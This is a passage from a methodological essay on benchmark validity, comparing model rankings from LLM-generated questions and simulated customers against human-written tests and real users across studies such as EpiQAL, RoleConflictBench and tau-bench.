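*RankJudge* had no same-generator baseline, which made the effect of changing generators hard to judge. *EpiQAL* nearly has one. The team ran the original pipeline, with Qwen as the generator, on 96 newly published articles from the same journal to test whether models had memorized the articles. They also ran it on 82 articles from the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, which also covers chronic and environmental disease. The published scores allow a comparison of all these rankings for the same 13 models.

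| What differs from the published benchmark | Articles | rho, subset A | rho, subset B | rho, subset C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles, same journal, same generator | 96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Articles from another journal, same generator | 82 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| New generator, same journal | 50 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The top row is the best available baseline, but it has almost twice as many articles as the bottom row, and halving the number of articles doubles the sampling variance. If the shortfall from a perfect correlation also doubles, which is only a rule of thumb, Qwen's own questions on about 50 new articles would give a rho of roughly 0.88 to 0.92. Subset A's 0.86 is then roughly what we would expect with no generator effect. Subset B is somewhat lower than the baseline, and subset C is clearly lower.

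Subset B also shows that the source documents affect the rankings. Changing the journal reordered the models more than changing the generator did, even though Qwen wrote both sets of questions. GPT-4.1-nano, for instance, fell from third to tenth. A team that replaces the generator and the source documents at the same time could easily attribute a change in rankings to the wrong one.

### The moving Qwen models

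In the last column of the regeneration results, Wei and colleagues leave out the three Qwen models and show that the agreement between generators doesn't depend on models related to the original generator. But on subset C, leaving them out raises the correlation from 0.74 to 1.00, so the ten other models kept essentially the same order, and nearly all of the reordering came from Qwen models changing places with them. For that to lower the correlation to 0.74, at least one Qwen model must have moved about five places.

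The correlation coefficients don't show whether the Qwen models rose or fell when DeepSeek wrote the questions. If they fell, they had probably benefited from questions that a Qwen model wrote. If they rose, Qwen's questions had been unusually hard for them. The individual scores on DeepSeek's questions would show which happened, but the paper reports only averages and correlations.

This result is tentative for two reasons. Each model answered at most 50 of the new questions, so a score near 0.4 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. And on subset B, leaving out the Qwen models lowers the correlation, so their positions were more stable than those of the other models. Still, the result is the only evidence in *EpiQAL* of an effect on the generator's own family, and a summary that the ranking is "largely preserved" omits it.

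The experiment can't test for bias toward the new generator's family, because the comparison excludes the DeepSeek models. The original ranking also doesn't show whether Qwen3-30B-A3B does better on questions it wrote. It came ninth of 15 models on subset B, but the researchers point out that rank alone doesn't test for bias. A model in ninth place could have come twelfth on another model's questions.

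### Does GPT-4.1 do better on its own stories?

*RoleConflictBench* was designed to measure whether models pay attention to how urgent a situation is. Each story has a narrator with two conflicting duties. For example, a father who works as a judge has a routine file to review, but his son has just been caught shoplifting. The evaluated model chooses which role should come first. GPT-4.1 described what is expected of people in 65 roles, wrote situations at three levels of urgency, and finally wrote the 13,914 stories. Every pair of roles appears in nine stories, one for each combination of urgency levels.

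For each pair, let p be the share of stories in which the model chooses the first role. A model that followed urgency alone would have p = 1 when the first role is more urgent, p = 0 when it is less urgent, and p = 0.5 when the two are equal. The sensitivity score adds up the squared distances from these targets, averaged over all pairs of roles:

S = 100 × average of [(p_more − 1)² + (p_equal − 0.5)² + (p_less − 0)²].

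Lower scores are better. Random choices would average 75, not the 50 that Shin and colleagues give. Their figure assumes exact probabilities, but each p is estimated from only three stories, and this sampling noise adds 25 points.

To check for generator bias, the team produced a second version of the dataset with Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested four of their ten models on it.

| Evaluated model | S on GPT-4.1's stories | S on Gemini 2.5 Flash's stories | Change |
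|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |

The four models rank in the same order on both versions, so rho is 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes first on both, including the stories GPT-4.1 wrote. Shin and colleagues see "a clear absence of self-preference advantage", because with such an advantage GPT-4.1 should have beaten the Gemini models on its own stories.

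That argument doesn't work, because a weaker model can get a boost from its own material and still score below a stronger one. To find the boost, one has to compare each generator's change in score between the two sets with the change for models that wrote neither, as Park's team did with Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both scored about 1.1 points higher on Gemini's stories than on GPT-4.1's, so Gemini's stories were slightly easier. GPT-4.1 scored 0.2 points lower on them. Relative to the two smaller models, GPT-4.1 therefore did 1.3 points better on its own stories than on Gemini's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.7 points better on its own than on GPT-4.1's. Gemini 2.5 Flash led GPT-4.1 by 1.2 points on GPT-4.1's stories and by 7.2 points on Gemini's.

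Both differences are in the direction expected from self-preference, as in the translation experiments by Xu and colleagues. It is harder to tell whether they are larger than noise, because the published scores have no margins of error. Suppose that S has a standard deviation of 50 points across role pairs, and that the second version has 1,546 pairs, like the first. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, each generator's relative advantage has a standard error of about 2.2 points. GPT-4.1's advantage of 1.3 points could easily be chance. Gemini's advantage of 4.7 points is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

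So the data are compatible with GPT-4.1 gaining nothing but don't establish it, and they give some reason to think that Gemini does gain. The smaller models are also imperfect controls, because each comes from the same company as one of the generators. But they changed by almost the same amount, so there is no sign of an advantage for a generator's whole family.

The team's description also doesn't specify whether Gemini wrote new expectations and situations or only new stories about the old ones. If it wrote everything, its situations may have differed more clearly in urgency than the old ones did, which might have helped some models more than others.

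The identical order, a rho of 1, is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match exactly only one time in 24, so the two versions clearly measure something in common. But the check can't show how the other six models would have ranked. On GPT-4.1's stories, six of the ten models scored between 75.2 and 80.4. If GPT-4.1-mini had gained 4.7 points on the others there, as Gemini did on its own stories, it would have risen from eighth place to fourth.

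*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system that generates tests of whether models write secure code, has better controls. Its developers built 40 alternative scenarios with a completely different group of models. They then tested both groups of builders, along with models that had helped build neither version, on the original and alternative scenarios. The two rankings had a rho above 0.9, both for code that works and for code that is also secure, and neither group of builders showed a systematic advantage on its own scenarios. Because the uninvolved models took both tests, a builder's advantage would have been visible even if it hadn't changed the builder's rank.

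## Synthetic question sets compared with human-written tests

Most experiments so far compare the model rankings produced by different question generators. Close agreement shows that a ranking is consistent, but not that it is valid, because two generators can share a fault. For example, both might produce only questions about facts stated outright in a document, so that models are ranked by recall when users need reasoning.

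Validity requires some consistency, but consistency doesn't require validity. Spearman's rho is a Pearson correlation between ranks, so if two generators' rankings have correlations a and b with the ranking from a valid test, their correlation with each other is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If the rankings from two generators each have a correlation of 0.9 with the valid ranking, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. But two rankings that agree perfectly with each other can have any correlation with the valid ranking, even a negative one.

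Checking validity therefore takes an outside standard. For simulated users this would be human users, and for questions about documents it can be a set of questions that people wrote about the same documents. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, made this comparison for 13 generators. (The first version, from May 2025, had "Synthetic Data" instead of "Generative" in its title. Majurski and Matuszek published the final version in a journal in 2026, with some different figures.)

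### A second test from the same passages

The method splits a document into its sections. The generator reads one section, lists the topics an expert should know, and writes one question per topic, with the correct answer and an explanation of why it is correct. The explanation only serves to reduce errors in the generator's answers and isn't part of the test. The evaluated models answer from what they learned in training, without seeing the document.

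Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of twelve existing datasets that pair a passage with a question and answer. The datasets include SQuAD (Wikipedia articles), PubMedQA (medical abstracts) and SecQA (a computer security textbook). The models that generated the synthetic questions ranged from Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

Many of the original questions make no sense without their passage. Llama-4-Maverick therefore turned "What day was the game played on?" into a question about the date of Super Bowl 50, and made up three wrong options. It reworked every dataset except SecQA in this way.

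### Accuracies and ranks

The study reports two correlations between the human and generated tests. Pearson's r uses the accuracies themselves:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x is accuracy on the human questions, y is accuracy on the generated ones, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Suppose four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on the human test and 90, 91, 92 and 99 on the generated one. The order is the same, so rho is 1, but r is only 0.89 because the gaps have changed. If every model instead scored exactly ten points higher on the generated test, r would be 1 as well. A high r therefore doesn't mean that the two tests give the same accuracies.

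The two coefficients also use different data here, since r is calculated from each model's accuracy on each dataset, while rho ranks the models by their average accuracy across datasets. A generator that makes some datasets much easier than others lowers r even if it doesn't change the ranking. This may partly explain why a pool of questions from several generators had an r of 0.74 but a rho of 0.91.

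The next table shows rho between the model rankings from each generator's questions and those from the human-written questions on six of the datasets. The possible values of rho imply that the study ranked 15 models on multiple-choice questions and 14 on open-ended ones.

| Generator | rho, multiple choice | rho, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 0.88 |
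| Gemma-3-27B | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Pool of several generators | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The best generators closely reproduce the human ranking. By the formula above, the rankings from Llama-4-Maverick's and Gemma-3-27B's multiple-choice questions must also correlate with each other at a rho of at least 0.85.

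Larger models are mostly better generators, but GPT-4.1-mini did worse on multiple choice than the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Generators that did well on multiple choice didn't always do well on open-ended questions, and the two sets of results had a rho of only about 0.5 across the twelve generators. Microsoft's phi-4 fell from 0.70 on multiple choice to 0.18 on open-ended questions. It often brought in material unrelated to the passage, and once wrote a question about British imperial education policy and modern leadership from a passage on Queen Victoria's lonely childhood.

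### When the questions are too easy

GPT-4.1-mini failed in a different way, by writing multiple-choice questions on which nearly every evaluated model scored close to 100%, so accuracy did little to separate strong models from weak ones. Over all the datasets, its rho with the human ranking was 0.742, compared with 0.923 for Llama-4-Maverick. Its r was only 0.276.

Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the length of GPT-4.1-mini's questions made them easier to answer. Longer questions tended to produce higher accuracy, with smaller models gaining the most, perhaps because the extra detail helps a model retrieve text from its training data. One of GPT-4.1-mini's questions was about how the overuse of antibiotics, particularly in livestock, speeds up bacterial resistance and what this means for global health. Two of the wrong options contradicted the question by denying that such use causes resistance,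 and the third was about limited use instead of overuse. A model could find the right answer from the wording, without knowing any biology. Llama-4-Maverick's question on the same topic was shorter, and all four of its options described a way in which resistance might spread.

Easy questions make a ranking less reliable because they leave few mistakes to tell the models apart. If one model answers 70% of questions correctly on average and another 80%, the weaker model will score higher on a 100-question test about 5% of the time, assuming independent errors. On an easier test of the same length that cuts both models' mistakes to a tenth, they average 97% and 98%. The weaker model will then score higher about a third of the time, because the gap between the models shrinks much more than the random error in each score. The easier test would need roughly 13 times as many questions to separate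 the two models equally well.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) used results from 30 benchmarks and 375 models and found that developers made more reliable decisions from small experiments when the benchmark separated models widely relative to the random variation in their scores.

GPT-4.1-mini's other results fit this explanation. Its rho rises to 0.84 on open-ended questions, which have no answer options that could reveal the correct answer. Its multiple-choice rho is also higher over all the datasets than over six of them, as expected if more questions average out the noise, although the set of evaluated models may also have changed.

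*SHELF* (2026), a benchmark on library catalog tasks, describes an experiment in which Gill and colleagues produced model-generated versions of two reading tests. The new questions were valid by the annotation guidelines but easier for models than the human originals. An annotator who checks only whether each question is clear and correctly answered could easily miss this problem, because they have no reason to reject a question that every model gets right.

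### Pooling and screening

Majurski and Matuszek recommend pooling questions from several reasonably capable generators. They warn that a poor generator can lower the quality of the pool, and advise validating the generators against human-written datasets first.

The results support both parts of this advice. The pool's multiple-choice rho of 0.97 is far above the average of 0.81 for single generators, but the pool included capable models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and left out GPT-4.1-mini, which gave it an advantage. The study also compared the pool with Llama-4-Maverick alone in both formats, using the original human questions and versions reworded by two other models. In these six comparisons, the pool tied twice and did worse four times. The pool mainly protects a builder who doesn't know which generator is best, and screening provides some of that information.

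A bad generator should hurt the pool more if its questions spread the models widely in the wrong order than if they are too easy. If five generators contribute equally and two models are ten points apart on four of the sets but only one point apart on the fifth, which is too easy, they will still be 8.2 points apart overall. The easy questions mostly add length without helping to separate the models, whereas wide gaps in the wrong order count in full against the correct ranking. On open-ended questions, phi-4 would therefore be a worse addition than GPT-4.1-mini.

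Another reason for pooling is generator self-preference, which Majurski and Matuszek describe as a known slight problem. Their own results apparently show none, because a model rarely scored highest on the questions it wrote. As with *RoleConflictBench*, this is inconclusive because the comparison doesn't account for how hard each generator's questions are.

### Other comparisons with human questions

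*YourBench* (2025) generates tests from any documents a user supplies. It uses several generators and a filter that checks whether the quotations cited for an answer appear in the source. To validate it, the researchers recreated seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, using a few Wikipedia pages for each subject. The new questions were harder than the originals, unlike those GPT-4.1-mini wrote, so generated tests don't have to be easy.

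The paper reports a rho of 1.00 between the models' average scores on the old and new versions, but only 0.30 for individual pairs of model and subject. Averaging over subjects can remove a lot of noise, but the lower figure is more relevant to a user who wants the best model for astronomy. The perfect correlation is also based on seven averages, although the experiment had eight models and seven subjects, which gives the 56 pairs in the paper. Either one model is missing, or the seven points are averages for subjects, in which case the correlation doesn't measure whether the models' ranking held.

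Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) report a less favorable result in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* They tested systems that look up passages in a document collection and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four collections, two public and two belonging to a software company. They then compared the resulting rankings with those from 94 to 100 human-written questions.

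When the four systems differed only in how they looked up passages, the rankings agreed fairly well. By one measure of answer quality, tau averaged 0.84, which means that on average about one of the six pairs of systems was reversed for every two collections. When the systems used five different language models, the rankings often disagreed, and some values of tau were negative.

The team suggests that GPT-4o's questions were simpler and more specific than real users' questions, and that they may have favored GPT-4o, one of the five models tested. Different answer keys can't fully explain the disagreement in rankings, which also appeared on measures that don't use a reference answer. Sampling noise probably contributed, since there were only about 100 questions and five models. Still, the results suggest that a generator validated on one kind of comparison may not be reliable for another.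 Retrieving more passages usually helps on any test, so that difference is easy to detect. Most benchmarks are used to choose between language models, which is harder.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compares human-written and generated search queries in one collection. Of its 82 queries, people wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older language model, wrote 13. Search systems generally scored higher on the generated queries, but their ranking changed less. *STCALIR* (2026), a legal search benchmark, reports a rank correlation (tau) of 0.72 to 0.91, which means that between 5% and 14% of system pairs switched order.

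Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that the collection favors systems built on the same model that helped create it. Their evidence that the queries contribute to this bias is a set of scatter plots. They use a regression to test whether GPT-4 as a judge favors GPT-based systems, and find a small effect on one of two measures, but the regression has no term for whether GPT-4's queries favor those systems. An effect from the queries would also be hard to establish with only 18 of them.

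### How good is the human standard?

A synthetic test can correlate poorly with a human-written test because models have memorized answers to the human-written one. The datasets that Majurski and Matuszek used are public, so some models may have seen the answers in training. If one model has memorized more answers than another, it will have an unfair advantage on the human-written test. Fresh questions would then measure knowledge more accurately but lower the correlation. Memorization can also raise the correlation, because both tests draw on the same public passages, and a model that has memorized the passages will do well on both.

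New documents reduce this problem. Majurski and Matuszek also generated tests from three recent documents, two of them published after the models' training data ended. But these documents had no human-written questions to compare against, so a test builder has to assume that a generator that did well on Wikipedia passages will also do well on a document such as a government policy paper.

Answer keys also contain errors. Majurski and Matuszek graded 120 generated science, math and psychology questions by hand and found that nine (7.5%) had wrong or unusable answers. One math question asked for an equation with a certain property, but its key listed only one of the many correct equations. They didn't grade the human-written questions this way, so it isn't clear which test had the better key. Random errors in a key mainly shrink the gaps between models. They do more harm in a public dataset,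 because a model that has memorized a wrong answer scores higher on that question than a model that answers correctly.

Noise in the human test also limits how high the correlation can go. As an approximation,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the correlations each test would have with a fresh version of itself. If both are 0.95, even a perfectly valid generator would reach only about 0.95. The best generators in the table may therefore be about as good as this comparison can show, and their order at the top means little. Splitting the human questions in half and comparing the two rankings would give a human counterpart to the same-generator baseline.

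Language models also reworded most of the questions in the human-written tests and wrote the wrong options, which affect how hard a multiple-choice question is. Llama-4-Maverick did this for the main results and was also the best generator. Its multiple-choice rho stayed between 0.95 and 0.98 when Gemma-3-27B or o4-mini did the rewording instead, which makes it less likely that its dual role explains its success. SecQA and PubMedQA were partly machine-generated from the start. SecQA's original multiple-choice questions were also so easy that the models' scores on them barely differed, the same fault that ruined GPT-4.1-mini's test.

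## Customer-service agents tested by different simulated users

Customer-service tests need a live user simulator instead of fixed questions, because a customer's next message depends on the tested model's last reply. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, a language model plays the customer for the whole conversation. The tested model is an *agent*, meaning it can act through software tools, for example by canceling an order.

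### How tau-bench works

Each task begins with a written instruction that only the simulated customer sees. It describes the customer's goal and constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has a company policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. It has to find out what the customer wants, check whether the policy allows it, and make the right changes.

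Tau-bench uses a program to score each task, as described in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The agent passes only if the final database matches the one outcome that counts as correct and the agent's messages include any facts the customer had to learn. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

Its 2025 successor, tau²-bench, adds telecom support. Customers have their own tools, such as a speed test on their phone, and the agent has to talk them through the steps. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapts the benchmark for Japanese. In one of its conversations, a weak agent tries to run the customer's speed test itself, gets an error and never recovers.

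The database check has faults that affect rankings. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instruction doesn't specify which one to use, so the agent passes only by luck. The scoring also discards conversations in which an agent keeps sending empty replies. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline conversations that way and scored 93.3, the best of 11 models. When Yano and colleagues counted such conversations as failures, it scored 28.7 and came last.

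### One simulated customer, unequal mistakes

A live simulator can make more mistakes with one agent than with another, as happened on the Japanese benchmark. GLM-5.2 played the customer in 342 retail conversations with each agent (114 tasks, three times each). GPT-5.6 Sol then read every failed conversation and attributed the failure to the agent, the customer or the benchmark. Yano and colleagues did this once with the customer's general instructions in Japanese and once with them in English. The customer wrote in Japanese both times.

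| Agent | Japanese instructions: successes (rank) | Failures blamed on the customer | English instructions: successes (rank) | Failures blamed on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 (1) | 16 | 299 (2) | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 279 (2) | 36 | 305 (1) | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 259 (3) | 15 | 258 (5) | 8 |
| gemma-4-31b | 249 (4) | 37 | 271 (3) | 19 |
| llm-jp-4.1-33b | 234 (5) | 21 | 260 (4) | 10 |

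With Japanese instructions, Qwen3.5-397B beats GLM-5.2 by 12 conversations. But the simulated customer's mistakes caused 20 more failures for GLM-5.2 than for Qwen3.5-397B, so they could account for the whole lead. In most of these failures, the customer ended the conversation before the agent had finished the task. An agent that needs more turns probably gives such a customer more chances to end the conversation early.

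English instructions cut these failures by roughly half or more. GLM-5.2 then came first, and gpt-oss-120b fell from third to fifth. The two rankings have a rho of 0.60 and a tau of 0.40, although the same model played the same customers in both cases. The reordering could be noise, because GLM-5.2 gained 18 conversations on Qwen3.5-397B, with a standard error of about 13.

A simulated customer can also help agents unequally. If it gives its name, order number and reason for calling in the first message, an agent that tends not to ask for them will fail less often. An agent that always asks gains nothing, so the gap between the two narrows. Unlike the memory benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, tau-bench doesn't fix the opening message, so the simulator controls how the customer's goal is worded and when the details are revealed.

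### Three simulators and four agents

In *Rufus-Air*, an Amazon report on training the model of that name, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how the simulator affects tau²-bench results. They ran four agents in all three domains and changed only the model that played the customer, using three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The tasks, tools, judge and agent settings stayed the same, and each agent attempted every task four times. The table gives success rates in percent, with ranks in parentheses.

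| Domain | Simulator | Rufus-Air (earlier checkpoint) | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Sonnet 4 | 74.0 (2) | 69.5 (3) | 65.0 (4) | 78.5 (1) |
| Airline | Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 (1) | 74.0 (3) | 70.5 (4) | 75.5 (2) |
| Airline | Sonnet 5 | 80.5 (2) | 77.0 (3) | 76.0 (4) | 86.0 (1) |
| Retail | Sonnet 4 | 69.1 (1) | 57.0 (4) | 68.4 (2) | 68.2 (3) |
| Retail | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6 (1) | 74.8 (3) | 73.7 (4) | 82.2 (2) |
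| Retail | Sonnet 5 | 86.6 (1) | 80.7 (3) | 75.7 (4) | 86.4 (2) |
| Telecom | Sonnet 4 | 84.4 (1) | 31.8 (4) | 33.3 (3) | 62.1 (2) |
| Telecom | Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 (1) | 25.7 (4) | 28.9 (3) | 57.5 (2) |
| Telecom | Sonnet 5 | 95.4 (1) | 32.7 (4) | 40.8 (3) | 72.4 (2) |

Every agent scores highest in every domain when Sonnet 5 simulates the user. GLM-4.5-Air's retail score changes most, rising 23.7 points from 57.0 with Sonnet 4 to 80.7 with Sonnet 5.

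In the team's main results, the final Rufus-Air model scores 85.3 in retail with Sonnet 5 as the customer. Qwen3.5's retail score of 62.6 comes from an NVIDIA report that doesn't name its simulator. Swapping only the simulated customer changed GLM-4.5-Air's score by more than the 22.7 points between these two models. Chang and colleagues warn readers about such comparisons.

The rankings changed less than the scores. With four agents, rho is 1 − D/10, where D is the sum of squared rank changes.

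| Simulators compared | Airline: rho (tau) | Retail: rho (tau) | Telecom: rho (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8 (0.67) | 0.4 (0.33) | 1 (1) |
| Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5 | 1 (1) | 0.4 (0.33) | 1 (1) |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.8 (0.67) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

In the airline domain, Rufus-Air and Nemotron-3-Super swap first place when Sonnet 4.5 simulates the customer. In retail, INTELLECT-3 ranks second with Sonnet 4 but last with the newer simulators, so the two agents below it each move up one place. In telecom, the ranking is the same with every simulator.

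The rankings change less between simulators when scores are averaged over the three domains. Rufus-Air comes first and Nemotron-3-Super second with every simulator. INTELLECT-3 is third with Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5, but GLM-4.5-Air is third by half a point with Sonnet 4.5.

### Which changes are more than noise?

Some of these ranks depend on a single conversation. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 114 in each of the other domains. Each task is attempted four times, so each score is based on 200 or 456 conversations. With Sonnet 4.5, Rufus-Air leads Nemotron-3-Super in the airline domain by half a point, or one conversation out of 200. With Sonnet 4, INTELLECT-3 leads Nemotron-3-Super in retail by one conversation out of 456.

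INTELLECT-3 goes from 11.4 points ahead of GLM-4.5-Air to 5.0 behind when the simulated user changes from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5. The retail test is easier with Sonnet 5, and the four scores rise by 16.7 points on average, but GLM-4.5-Air gains 23.7 points and INTELLECT-3 only 7.3.

That is a swing of 16.4 points. If the attempts are independent, its standard error on these tasks is at most about 4.2 points. The swing is the largest of the 54 such comparisons possible from the table, but nearly four standard errors is still too much to explain by chance, so the simulator did change the gap between these agents. It's less certain that GLM-4.5-Air is the better of the two with the newer simulators, because it leads by only 1.1 and 5.0 points there.

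Chang and colleagues don't explain why the two agents responded so differently. The two agents and Rufus-Air share a base model, so the agents' later training probably caused the difference.

The agents' order in telecom stayed the same mostly because the gaps are wide. With Sonnet 4, Rufus-Air leads Nemotron-3-Super by 22 points, and Nemotron-3-Super leads the third-place agent by 29. The bottom two are only 1.5 points apart, so noise could easily have reversed them. Switching the simulator from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 still lowered all four agents' telecom scores, by 4.4 to 9.0 points, although it raised all four retail scores.

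The report's statement that Rufus-Air ranks first in retail with all three simulators is true only of the earlier checkpoint, saved before training ended. The final model scored 85.3 with Sonnet 5, below Nemotron-3-Super's 86.4, and the team didn't test it with the other simulators.

All three simulators come from one company that made none of the agents, so the experiment can't show whether a simulator favors agents from its own family. A simulator from another company might change the agents' ranking more.

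### When people play the customer

As with generated question sets, agreement between simulators wouldn't prove them right, so the test needs people.

Seshadri and colleagues had people play the customer in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o always as the agent. They had first run each candidate task five times with GPT-4o playing both roles, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each completed four tasks. They were divided into nine groups by country, age and, within the United States, dialect. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and one had 22.

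The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants. With the simulated customer, the average over the six levels is 50% by construction, so the two look close. To see whether they also agree level by level, the team used a calibration error,

error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … ,

where h is the success rate with people at one level, s is the rate with the simulator, and w is that level's share of the human conversations. This error was 15.1 points. On the tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

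Luck probably explains part of the difference on the hardest tasks. A task with a 30% success rate has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so tasks chosen because they failed five times tend to have higher success rates than those failures suggest. The drop at the 60% level is harder to attribute to luck, because retail tasks average about 68% with this simulator and repeated simulations should have risen from 60% toward that average.

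Such errors could distort a ranking when agents have different strengths. If a simulated customer makes exchanges too hard and cancellations too easy, an agent that is unusually good at exchanges gets too little credit.

The agent's success rate also varied with the customer's dialect, from 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English to 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or older, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The calibration error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points against 11.7. One ranking may therefore not hold for all customers, since an agent that copes well with several dialects could lead among some groups and trail among others. The study couldn't check this because it tested only one agent.

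The team also compared four simulators on all 115 retail tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate (%), with standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 ± 3.5 |

The 9-point range is smaller than the largest shift in the Amazon report, but it is big enough to reorder agents if changing the simulator affects some more than others. Seshadri and colleagues point out that newer models' training data may have included tau-bench. A simulator trained on the tasks could steer the conversation toward the right answer, and part of the increase would then come from memorization.

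### An easier customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, with 451 people and all 165 tau-bench tasks. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task, so the team could also measure how much people differ from one another. GPT-5.2 was the agent, and 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks.

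The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers being too helpful. Simulated customers tend to provide names and order numbers unprompted, whereas real people often start with a vague request and leave the agent to ask for details. Simulated customers are also wordier and more polite. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

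When models trained specifically to imitate users played the customer, agents succeeded less often than they did with human customers. The team attributes this to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions, since by most of its measures they behaved less like people than the general-purpose models did.

Zhou and colleagues ranked the simulators on an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four scores compare the simulators' behavior with people's, one compares their ratings of the agent, and one uses a calibration error like the one above. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

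The index isn't a good guide to the agent's success rate. GPT-4o scored only 71.2, partly because of its style, but its calibration error of 0.096 was the lowest in the published selection of 16 simulators. GPT-5.1 scored higher on the index, at 73.5, but had an error of 0.172. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an error of 0.119, and the corresponding error between groups of people was 0.081.

Participants also judged whether the agent had solved their problem, and their judgments were almost unrelated to the results of the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were playing a role and may have missed errors in the database, so their judgments aren't necessarily correct. But ranking agents by database success could give very different results from ranking them by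 customer satisfaction, even with real people in every conversation.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested whether a more lifelike simulated customer gives a more accurate success rate. They used 483 of the human conversations with GPT-5.2, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 Mini as a plain simulator, the agent's success rate was 9 points off. When the same simulator used an existing method for writing realistic personas, it scored best on both tests of natural behavior, but the success rate was 22 points off. The choice of model mattered too, since Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B, both without personas, were each 21 points off.

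### A right success rate and a right ranking

None of these studies had people test several customer-service agents, so they can't show which simulator ranks agents correctly. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge this and call for human studies with more than one agent.

A simulator can estimate one agent's success rate accurately and still rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A succeeds with 60% of real customers and agent B with 55%. A simulator that gives them 75% and 70% is 15 points too high for both but ranks them correctly. One that gives them 60% and 65% is exactly right for A but ranks B first. In a study that tested only A, the second simulator would look better.

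*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* compares rankings directly, although for a different kind of work. Its 351 sessions come from real users who asked agents to build web apps, games, designs and similar products. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled each user reaction, and each agent's score was

satisfaction = (acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labeled reactions.

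A stop here means the user ended the session. The reference ranking came from the same calculation on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

The researchers also scored how closely each simulator's users resembled the real ones, both as a group and session by session. The overall score is the geometric mean of these two scores and a third, which measures agreement with the reference on both the order of the agents and the gaps between them.

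| Simulator | Agreement with real users' ranking | Resemblance as a group | Resemblance session by session | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
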